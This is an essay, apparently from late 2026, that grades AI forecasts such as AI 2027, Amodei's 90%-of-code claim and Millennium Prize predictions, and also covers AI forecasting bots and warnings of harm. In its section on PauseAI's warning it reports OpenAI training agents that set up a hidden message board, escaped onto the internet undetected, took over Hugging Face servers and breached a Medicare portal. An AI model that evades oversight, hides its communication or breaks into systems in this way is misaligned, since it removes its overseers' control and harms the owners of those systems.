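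| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 10% that AI solves one, or substantially helps to, by 2027 | 0.81 |
| Todd | After August 2025 | 7% that AI solves one by December 2027 | 0.86 |
| Leading human and AI forecasters | Summer 2026 | 5% that AI solves one in 2026 | 0.90 |

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, who gave 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The question also counted substantial help from AI, so it should have been easier to satisfy than the others.

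*2025 in AI predictions* correctly marks McLau's forecast as false, because 2025 ended without a solution. Yet his Brier score is the best in the table. The questions differ, so the scores don't rank the forecasters fairly, but they do show two kinds of error. McLau was wrong by less than a year. The people who gave 5% in the summer of 2026 considered an event very unlikely a few months before it happened. The second error would have been much worse for someone preparing for that event.

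Bad luck is a weak explanation for these misses, because so many groups missed in the same direction and AI went on to solve hundreds of other problems within weeks. It remains possible because the forecasts all concern one event, and events that a well-calibrated person gives a 5% chance still happen one time in twenty. Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

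The definition also affects when forecasters can settle such a question. Official validation of a Millennium solution could take several years, according to Todd. If a question requires that validation, a forecaster who gave AI no chance might not get a bad score until years after AI has solved the problem.

### Grading AI 2027

A probability is enough for one event, but a scenario describes a whole path. *AI 2027*, whose stated goal was predictive accuracy, named values for test scores, revenue and computing power month by month. Lifland and Kokotajlo grade such predictions by pace. In simplified form:

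> pace = time the scenario allowed for a change ÷ time the change actually took

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company reaching a value of $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that value by October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

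The other results varied just as much. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace. The time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with the curve the model should have produced, but at 0.66 times when compared with the graph the project published, which contained an error. The first figure is useful for judging the model, but the public had only the published graph to go on.

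The overall grade rose from about 65% of the scenario's pace in February 2026 to about 75% in July. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. It had also removed some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of those was the very slow SWE-bench result, so part of the improvement may come from their removal.

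The project graded its own work. It chose the measures, the method of averaging and which predictions had become too old to include, and each choice can move the result by ten points or more. To its credit, it published its figures in a spreadsheet and listed failures that the average doesn't include. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which did not happen, and the leading American companies were less secure than the fictional one. The least accurate numerical prediction was for public concern about AI. The project now wonders whether it picked the wrong survey. That may be true, but forecasters seldom have such doubts about the measures on which they did well.

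Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, but he relies on the project's own range of 70–90%, so his verdict is not independent. An assessment by an outside grader who chose the measures in advance would be more convincing.

The exact pace matters because the project also uses it to make new predictions. Kokotajlo calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. A disagreement over how to average old predictions can therefore move the date by more than half a year. The pace also need not stay constant. Three months later, METR's study led the same forecasters to estimate that AI's contribution to progress was ahead of the scenario.

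### Errors that repeat

Forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores in most of these exercises since 2021. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that the crowd in an earlier contest also underestimated benchmark scores, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. AI Digest's survey is a partial exception, because its respondents were close on several tests and overestimated scores on SWE-bench.

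Forecasts have not always underestimated AI progress. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers were reasonably well calibrated overall, according to Planned Obsolescence. Progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics, and faster in language, including programming. In the 2022 survey, researchers expected some tasks, such as writing a school history essay, to be years away, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do them within months. Language and programming have since become the centre of the field, which may be why forecasts now mostly underestimate progress. Recent surprises give much less support to claims about events that require robots, such as AI doing every kind of human work.

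Some of the error on benchmarks may come from the tests themselves. Forecasters tend to choose well-known tests, and companies work hardest on those, so scores can rise faster than the general ability they are supposed to measure. Epoch AI notes that some people's whole job is to raise scores on SWE-bench. This explanation does not apply to the open problems in mathematics, which nobody had designed as a test and which had no answers to learn.

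Forecasts about the economy are harder to interpret. Predicting little change in GDP or employment over a year or two is nearly always safe, whatever one believes about AI, and the 2022 tournament's no-change rule shows how well such a forecast can score without any insight. Its success is evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026. But someone who expects a sudden change in 2028 would also have expected very little by now, so these results don't favor the view that little will change over that one. Revenue is a better test, because forecasters expected large growth and their estimates were still too low.

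### Whether a good record on benchmarks helps with superintelligence

The size of the error in one forecast doesn't show how much to correct forecasts of other milestones. In December 2024, researchers expected AI to take about 30 years to solve a famous mathematical problem, and it took 21 months, about 17 times as fast. The October 2023 survey gave 2047 as the date for high-level machine intelligence. Dividing that wait by 17 would have put its arrival in early 2025, but it did not arrive. The error in mathematics is still a good reason to distrust the late dates that the same researchers gave for similar work, such as proving theorems or writing programs.

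The Forecasting Research Institute compared the accuracy of participants in the 2022 tournament on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters had much the same range of views about catastrophe by 2100. This gives little support for adopting the superintelligence dates of the forecasters with the best short-term records. However, the comparison used only 38 questions, most of them not about AI, so it could have missed a modest relationship.

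Similarly, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but chance could explain the difference.

Epoch AI points out that a forecaster may expect machines to take decades to match people at everything and still predict rapid gains on benchmarks, because they think benchmarks measure only a small part of what work requires. Ege Erdil, who has publicly argued that such machines are decades away, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagree about this. If both correctly predict next year's benchmark scores, the result won't show which of them is right about when machines will match people at everything. To find out, they would have to forecast something they disagree about, such as how many of a company's research projects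 AI will complete without help by a certain date.

The review of the field recommends holding tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away and recording how each type of forecaster performs, to help decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. It is not yet known whether short-term skill carries over to long-range forecasts, but the tournaments would be useful even if it doesn't, because the milestones are themselves warnings. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030, by which time many of today's deadlines will have passed. The Institute hopes the results will show whether forecasters who are accurate over five to eight years tend to hold particular views about the long term.

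One of those questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, both poor on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst. If he doesn't, both scores will be below 0.01, and readers will learn almost nothing about which group had better judgement.

### AI systems as forecasters

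ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters at predicting future events. In July 2026 the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the answers of several models. The Institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

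In a more direct comparison, Metaculus ran a tournament in the first months of 2026 for 173 bots, with 297 scored questions, and compared a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* puts the professionals ahead by 1.25 points a question, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

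How good a bot looks depends on whom it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd in a spring tournament with 1,130 human entrants, which put it in the top 3%. But it also ranked 33rd against only the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, behind more than half of them. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the following tournament. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. He has changed his mind, though he now also works with an AI forecasting company.

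Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the supposedly harder questions on ForecastBench include some that a sports or climate database can nearly answer, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record. It also suspects that the best systems may be partly copying prediction market prices. The firm has an interest in the answer, but its objection matters for deadline claims because there is no market with a good record on superintelligence and no database that can settle when people will lose control of AI.

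Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, asks how far the success of AI forecasters extends beyond ordinary questions. A team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI can cheaply answer hundreds of questions whenever the news changes. A government could ask an AI every week for the probability of each sign that AI research is becoming automated, and track how the probabilities change.

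Policymakers also need conditional forecasts, such as how the risk would change if companies slowed down. When the Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They have probably improved since, but nobody has good measurements yet. Even a good conditional forecast may not show what a policy would cause. For example, if governments slow AI development only after an alarming accident, the years with a slowdown may be more dangerous than average, even though the slowdown itself reduces the danger.

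The Institute is studying this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again many times, so they know what the decision caused and can check the AI's forecast against it. Nobody can replay the development of AI, so good results in the game would be only indirect evidence about forecasts of AI progress.

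So far, AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, as human forecasters have. Leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance of a Millennium Prize problem being solved in 2026, only months before it happened. Many AI forecasters also use the same few underlying models, so their agreement on a date is weak evidence. It is worth recording their forecasts on nearer questions, such as METR's next time horizon measurement, and checking whether they are still too low before using them for AI timelines.

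## How confident predictions by named people turned out

Surveys and forecasting panels have mostly underestimated AI progress, but the best-known predictions by individuals have more often set dates that were too early. *2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the predictions it graded about 2025 had overestimated AI. It suggests this is because people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect impressive results.

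AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares dates that people volunteered in public with survey answers from similar groups. The public dates were roughly a decade earlier. The comparison is rough, and about half of the surveys gave dates close to the public ones. But people with surprising predictions have more reason to announce them, so a list of famous predictions is a poor guide to what researchers as a group believed.

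### From Simon to Altman

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work" that a person can do. That deadline passed in 1985, and 41 years later machines still can't do all the work of a plumber or a nurse. Simon didn't write "may" or "probably", so this is a clear miss. In 1958, he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after the prediction.

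In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, which meant by 1978 at the latest. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. The quotation is therefore better evidence of what *Life* told its readers than of what Minsky believed, and any list of expert errors that includes it should mention the dispute.

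Checking the original wording can also show that a prediction counted as failed is still open. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years". Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that lists failed predictions, counted this one as failed in 2023. In the same essay, however, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, which leaves four years for the prediction to come true.

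Geoffrey Hinton said at a 2016 conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He gave ten years as the upper limit, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores public predictions about AI, counts Hinton's prediction as missed because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023.

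A rising headcount doesn't quite test Hinton's prediction, because software could read scans better than people while hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also carry out procedures and advise other doctors. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates the prediction about AI from the advice to stop training radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly, meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

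That is a fair clarification of the prediction, but the advice still made sense only if AI was about to take over most of the job. The advice was also the part that could have done damage. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have begun to fall in the early 2020s. The ledger cites a 2025 journal article that describes a significant shortage even without such a freeze.

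Elon Musk wrote in 2024 that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". The ledger counts this as a miss. *2025 in AI predictions* calls it mostly false, but adds that the claim is hard to judge because AI is so much better at some things than at others. During 2025 Musk expected digital superintelligence, which he defined as smarter than any human at anything, that year or "next year for sure". He had postponed the date by a year, chosen a harder milestone and expressed more confidence. The new deadline is 31 December 2026. With 25 days left, AI is still worse than people at some things, including inventing training methods, which Epoch AI tested in October.

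Sam Altman made a milder prediction in January 2025, when he wrote on his blog that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. The ledger lists this as missed too, which seems harsh, because "may" commits him to very little and "the first" agents would be enough. Anthropic reports that its code output per engineer began to climb in 2025, once Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it. Altman was about right if changes at a few software companies are enough, but wrong if he meant the whole economy, since there is no large effect on employment or GDP even in late 2026.

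### Ninety per cent of whose code

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most closely examined of these predictions in March 2025. Speaking of a world in which AI writes 90% of the code, he said "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He added that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it. People often quote the second prediction without the "may".

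The six months ended in September 2025. In October Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he said it was true of many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published that month, gave a lower estimate, with AI writing around 50% of the code that Anthropic staff merged into its shared codebase. The share was probably closer to 90% if the count included every useful script that someone ran once and threw away.

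Redwood Research chose the interpretation kindest to Amodei, since he had said "the code", not "our code". Other companies were further behind. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide between May and July 2026. They said agents had fully written an average of about 47% of their code in the previous month, and only about 22% left more than 80% of it to agents.

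| Meaning of "the code" | AI's share | Had it reached 90% by September 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything useful at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Closer to 90% than to 50% in October 2025 | Possibly |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | No |
| New code at Google | 50% in autumn 2025, 75% in April 2026 | No |
| Work of professional developers worldwide | About 47% in mid-2026 | No |

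The JetBrains figure is the least exact. Developers estimated in broad bands how much of their code was written by agents, with AI assistance and by hand, and the average shares add up to 112%. Still, no plausible correction would raise the 47% figure to 90%.

Amodei was still closer than most people would have guessed at the time. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged. If the share was 50% in October 2025 and 80% in May 2026, the odds that Claude wrote a given line quadrupled from 1:1 to 4:1 in seven months. At that rate they would reach 9:1, or 90%, in September 2026, 18 months after the prediction. Redwood Research had expected reaching 90% to take 9 to 15 months. Anthropic considers its figure of over 80% conservative, partly because it can't trace every line Claude wrote, so the true date may be somewhat earlier.

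Having AI write 90% of code would also affect programmers less than many listeners assumed. Redwood Research guessed that it would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with little value. Anyone who took Amodei's prediction to mean that programmers had six months left was wrong about both the date and the effect on programmers.

### Forecasts that came too late

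Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in July 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would likely emerge within a year. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy". AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who predicted anything like that year's progress in mathematics.

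The year Schmidt had allowed ended in July, so strictly he missed by about two months. Marcus could point to that, but his objection hadn't been that Schmidt was slightly too early. Someone who planned on AI mathematicians by the summer of 2026 would have been roughly ready for them, but would not have prepared at all if they had believed Marcus.

Marcus did well when he gave a number and a date. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of the year no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. *2025 in AI predictions* grades that as correct, with AI perhaps solving one. His record suggests taking dated forecasts from sceptics and enthusiasts more seriously than general dismissals or enthusiasm.

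Some of the people closest to the technology also expected too little. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, then announced the Navier–Stokes solution in 2026. In the same year, Michael Druggan bet another forecaster $1,000 over whether the mathematician Daniel Litt would say by the end of 2030 that AI had produced interesting mathematical research. Both evidently thought the question might take five years to settle.

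Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected METR's time horizon to double about every 170 days and reach two working weeks (80 hours) around the start of 2028. The doubling time is now about 110 days. At that pace, the horizon would grow from METR's November figure of 27 hours to 80 hours in May 2027, roughly eight months ahead of his forecast.

### A scenario written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026 in detail, so readers can check dozens of its statements against what happened.

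Several of Kokotajlo's predictions match well with what happened. He expected companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training the largest models of 2023, and Altman said that year that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Kokotajlo also foresaw a wave of excitement about chatbots. He expected genuinely useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026, which was late if anything, because by then agents were writing nearly half of professional developers' code. He expected AI to play the negotiation game *Diplomacy* as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already among the top 10% of players in an online league in November 2022.

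Kokotajlo's predictions about politics were his least accurate. He expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories much more than they have. In the other predictions too, forecasts of what AI can do have been more accurate than forecasts of how it affects society.

The website of AI 2027, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, says his 2021 scenario "held up well". That is a fair description of the technical parts, but it comes from his own project. The scenario is also a selected example, since many people speculated about AI in 2021 and this piece is still discussed because so much of it came true.

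### Whether AI is always twenty years away

Critics of the field have long joked that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested that claim in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had systematically searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which included a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one year. If someone gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. He had to use his judgement for phrases such as "during this century".

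The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. But in 34 of the 95 predictions (36%), the date was 16 to 25 years away when the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala suggest that people choose a date about twenty years off because it is close enough to make their work seem important and too distant to embarrass them during their careers. They found much less support for another theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predicted dates they could check were within five years of the predictor's expected death.

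Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts predicted no differently from non-experts, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column they took to mean "expert" recorded how someone had reached a prediction. Some people, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

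Armstrong then sorted the predictors again, this time by what they did:

| Group | Share of predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Share more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The clustering remains after the correction but is weaker, because the new range covers 15 years instead of ten. It is half as strong among other AI researchers as among those working on AGI. Some groups contain only about a dozen people, so one or two predictions can change a percentage substantially.

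Six predictions from before 1980 don't fit the joke. All six gave dates less than 30 years ahead, the median for the whole set, and AI Impacts calculates that all six would fall below the median by chance only 1.6% of the time. Today's deadline claims don't fit it either, because "fewer than 100 weeks" and "the end of the decade" are much too soon for anyone to suspect the speaker of choosing a distant date to protect their reputation. Simon's prediction of twenty years and Minsky's disputed prediction of three to eight are still a reason for caution, because they show that leading researchers can be sincere, specific and wrong by decades.

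### Counting missed dates or measuring the delay

As of August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its twelve forecasts, one as a hit and four as misses. The misses were forecasts by Hinton, Amodei, Musk and Altman, so every company leader with a settled forecast had missed. Todd's review of the past 18 months, however, found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that a reader who took "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

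Both can be right, because a strict deadline treats a delay of two months the same as one of forty years. The next table applies both rules to the same predictions:

| Prediction | Time allowed | By strict date | By delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, computer chess champion (1958) | 10 years | Missed | Took 39 years, about 4 times as long |
| Simon, machines can do any human work (1965) | 20 years | Missed | Hasn't happened after 61 years, so over 3 times as long |
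| Hinton, AI does better than radiologists at their whole job (2016) | 5 years | Missed | Hasn't happened after 10 years, so over 2 times as long |
| Amodei, 90% of code merged at Anthropic (2025) | 6 months | Missed | Over 80% after 14 months, so perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as long |
| Schmidt, world-class AI mathematicians (2025) | 12 months | Missed | About 14 months, 1.2 times as long |

In a strict ledger, bold claims can mostly be scored first because they tend to have the shortest deadlines. Seven of the twelve forecasts were still open, including AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is a decade away. If LeCun is right, his forecast can't be marked correct until the 2030s, while a company leader's promise of something within a year can be checked within a year. The 20% success rate will probably change as the longer-range forecasts come due.

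The ledger lists only one hit, Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But the ledger's strict rule leaves out the probability he gave. When he and Paul Christiano recorded their disagreement in early 2022, Yudkowsky put the chance at no less than 16% and Christiano put it at 8%. Yudkowsky hadn't said that it would happen, but he was closer than Christiano. If his figure is taken as exactly 16%, their Brier scores are 0.71 and 0.85.

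Estimates of the delay are biased because they can include only predictions that have already come true. Todd's review covers 18 months, so if a six-month forecast made at the start of that period takes three years to come true, he would count it as unfinished rather than late. The upper end of "six to 18" may therefore partly reflect how long he had been watching. The cutoff also matters for Simon's forecasts, which would have looked very different in a review that ended in 1975.

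With that warning, the rule gives a rough correction for short-term claims by company leaders. It turns "100 weeks" into 100 to 300 weeks, or about two to six years. Someone planning a law should take both ends of that range seriously. No evidence supports applying the correction to claims by campaigners or to events as different as losing control of AI. The maths results also show that planners should expect little or no delay for some milestones.

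A forecaster's success rate also depends on how partial successes are counted. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partial hits get half credit, and 67% if they get full credit.

### Predictions of harm

People score predictions of harm far less often, partly because those who warn of harm seldom give a date or a probability.

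In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI described these uses as possibilities and said it wasn't sure that withholding the model was the right decision. It released the model in stages and published the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have cited this as a false alarm ever since. People did later use stronger models for all three purposes, so the fear was reasonable about language models in general but too early about GPT-2.

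The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. The six months were the length of the requested pause, not a forecast of when disaster would strike, so the fact that they passed without a catastrophe doesn't count against the letter. The incidents of 2026 support its most testable statement, that nobody, including the developers, could reliably control such systems.

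The fear that deepfakes would disrupt elections was tied to a specific year, 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation, including the AI-generated kind, as the most severe global risk over the next two years. The same month, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the primary. But the expected surge did not happen. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that half of the cases weren't meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections.

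This is the clearest failed prediction among the warnings of harm. The warnings themselves may be part of the reason, since platforms and election officials had prepared. But few people seem to have made a serious attempt, which suggests that preparation explains only part of it. A false story in plain text already reached the voters who wanted to believe it.

In 2025, Brundage wrote that AI capable of causing a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, seemed likely to arrive that year. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this "likely false", since there is no strong sign that it happened. But Brundage predicted only the capability, which could exist for some time before anyone misused it. Anthropic says that in the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks. Finding flaws so that their owners can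 fix them is not the same as causing billions in damage, but an attacker would start with the same skill, so Brundage may have been early by months rather than years.

In August 2026, the campaign group PauseAI issued the most urgent of these warnings, *Into the endgame*. It said the next generation of AIs would probably bring either a loss of human control or a large-scale catastrophe, and told laboratory staff there was "no time left".

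The warning drew on real events. In PauseAI's account, AI agents that OpenAI was training on isolated machines set up a hidden message board, hacked their way onto the internet on 26 May and went unnoticed until 4 July. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training two days later. By 16 July the agents had got out again and taken over servers at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that the attack came from its own systems.

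PauseAI is a campaign group, but other sources also report the incidents it describes. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October, OpenAI had itself published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. In another incident that year, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable.

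OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since August, and by 6 December nobody had reported a catastrophe or a lasting loss of control. This doesn't prove the warning wrong, because PauseAI didn't say which models make up "the next generation" or when it would arrive. Its supporters can say that the dangerous one is still in training, and they could say the same next year. The warning is almost impossible to refute because it has no date, though the incidents make it more credible than it would have been in 2023.

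### Why survival proves little

Jacob Coxon warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Anyone who checks this warning in 2031 will find that it didn't come true, because extinction would have left nobody to check. The recorded success rate of extinction forecasts is therefore always zero, however good the forecasts are.

Suppose 1,000 planets each have a 50% chance of destroying themselves this year, and a forecaster on each one says so. A year later, about 500 planets are left, and people on all of them remember their forecaster as having frightened everybody for nothing. All 1,000 forecasters had the odds right, but their warnings look false in every surviving record because the planets where disaster struck left none.

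A year without a catastrophe is some evidence that the risk was lower than some people said, even if nobody would have survived to observe one. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed the other outcome, but should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Some philosophers reject this reasoning in cases where every observer would have died, but Leslie's example is a strong argument against their view.

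A safe year is stronger evidence against a forecast of high risk than against a forecast of low risk. Suppose a reader is undecided between Christiano's estimate of about 10% for the next year and a sceptic's 0.1%. If the year passes safely, the reader's confidence in Christiano's estimate should fall only from 50% to 47%, because both estimates made a safe year likely. If the higher estimate had been 90%, confidence in it should fall from 50% to 9%. Most prominent warnings give figures closer to 10% than to 90%, or no figure at all.

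After ten years without a catastrophe, the reader's confidence in a constant risk of 10% a year would have fallen to 26%. But few people who worry about AI believe the risk is constant. They expect it to grow with the technology, so the fact that GPT-4 killed nobody in 2023 is very weak evidence of what AI will be able to do in 2027.

Smaller harms leave people alive to check whether forecasts of them were right. They are also evidence about larger harms. If advanced AI is hard to control, a fatal failure should come after lesser ones, such as agents that evade restrictions, break into other people's systems or hide what they have done. If 2026 had passed without any such failures, that would have been evidence against warnings of a takeover.

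Instead, a number of such incidents happened that year. Suppose a reader thought they had an 80% chance of happening by now if AI is fundamentally hard to control, and a 40% chance if engineers can fix the problems as they appear. The incidents should then double the reader's odds that AI is fundamentally hard to control, raising a 20% belief to 33%. They shouldn't settle the matter, because people who think the problems are fixable also expect some to occur.

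The most useful forecasts of harm concern events more severe than these incidents but short of extinction. Brundage's threshold of billions in damage or hundreds of deaths is a good example, provided the forecast is that such an incident will happen, not just that it could. PauseAI's "large-scale catastrophe" would also work if the group specified which models and what scale it meant. People would then be alive to confirm the forecast if it came true, and could count it against the forecaster if it didn't.

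## Stating a deadline and revising it

To let others check a deadline claim, its author should state all five parts (event, probability, date, condition and lead time), explain how they reached the date, and say what would change their mind. They should also give the day they made the claim, so that the countdown has a fixed end.

### "Fewer than 100 weeks", written out

Suppose a campaigner says on 6 December 2026 that "we have fewer than 100 weeks", and a listener asks for the rest. The campaigner's answers might look like this (the probabilities are invented):

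| Part | The campaigner's answer |
|---|---|
| Event | A leading company could do all its AI research without human researchers (the SAR milestone), in the opinion of an outside evaluator with access to the company |
| Probability | 50% |
| Date | By 5 November 2028 |
| Condition | No company or government deliberately delays the event by three months or more |
| Lead time | 18 months for a law that limits automated AI research, so legislators must start by early May 2027 |
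| Method | The AI Futures Project's November forecasts, moved later because they depend heavily on data from one company |
| What would change the author's mind | 80% if a leading company stops hiring programmers by the end of June 2027 because it no longer needs them, 40% if none does |

A speech could say this in two sentences: "There is an even chance that by November 2028 AI will be able to run a leading company's research without people, unless someone slows it down. A law takes about 18 months, so legislators need to start by May 2027." A listener can still disagree with any part of this. For example, someone who finds an even chance of being late unacceptable will want legislators to start sooner.

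The figures in the last row have to be consistent with the 50%. If the campaigner thinks there is a 25% chance that a company will stop hiring programmers by June, and would raise the probability to 80% if one did, the probability must fall to 40% if none does (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%). A campaigner who would raise the probability in the first case but not lower it in the second should already be giving a figure above 50%.

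Even careful speakers tend to leave the probability vague. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to work out how likely Anthropic thought its own prediction was. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, but Anthropic did not always use that wording. Redwood Research disagreed with the prediction. It expected that by early 2027 AI would perhaps double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies, and would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full working day. It thought Anthropic's prediction would be clearly false by the middle of 2027, though this could take longer to establish if companies kept their most powerful systems to themselves.

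### A year in the title

The introduction to *AI 2027* calls the scenario "one of many possible futures", and the story has two endings, but the title gives a single year and no probability. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team started the first draft in January 2024. By publication on 3 April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write down what was most likely, and that one could debate "whether that means the median or the mode".

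On 22 November 2025, 33 weeks after publication, the authors added a note to the AI 2027 website "to prevent misunderstandings". In it, they explain that they don't know exactly when AGI will arrive, that 2027 was their most likely year, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The note is accurate, but "somewhat longer" meant one year later for Kokotajlo and four years later for Lifland. The authors could easily have printed both medians under the title in April.

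When the project published later dates that winter, *Inc* reported that an expert who had "predicted AI would end humanity in 2027" was changing his timeline. *The Guardian* wrote that a leading expert had delayed the possible destruction of humanity. Both headlines described a revised forecast as a retreat from a promise, but the project replied that it had never been confident about 2027.

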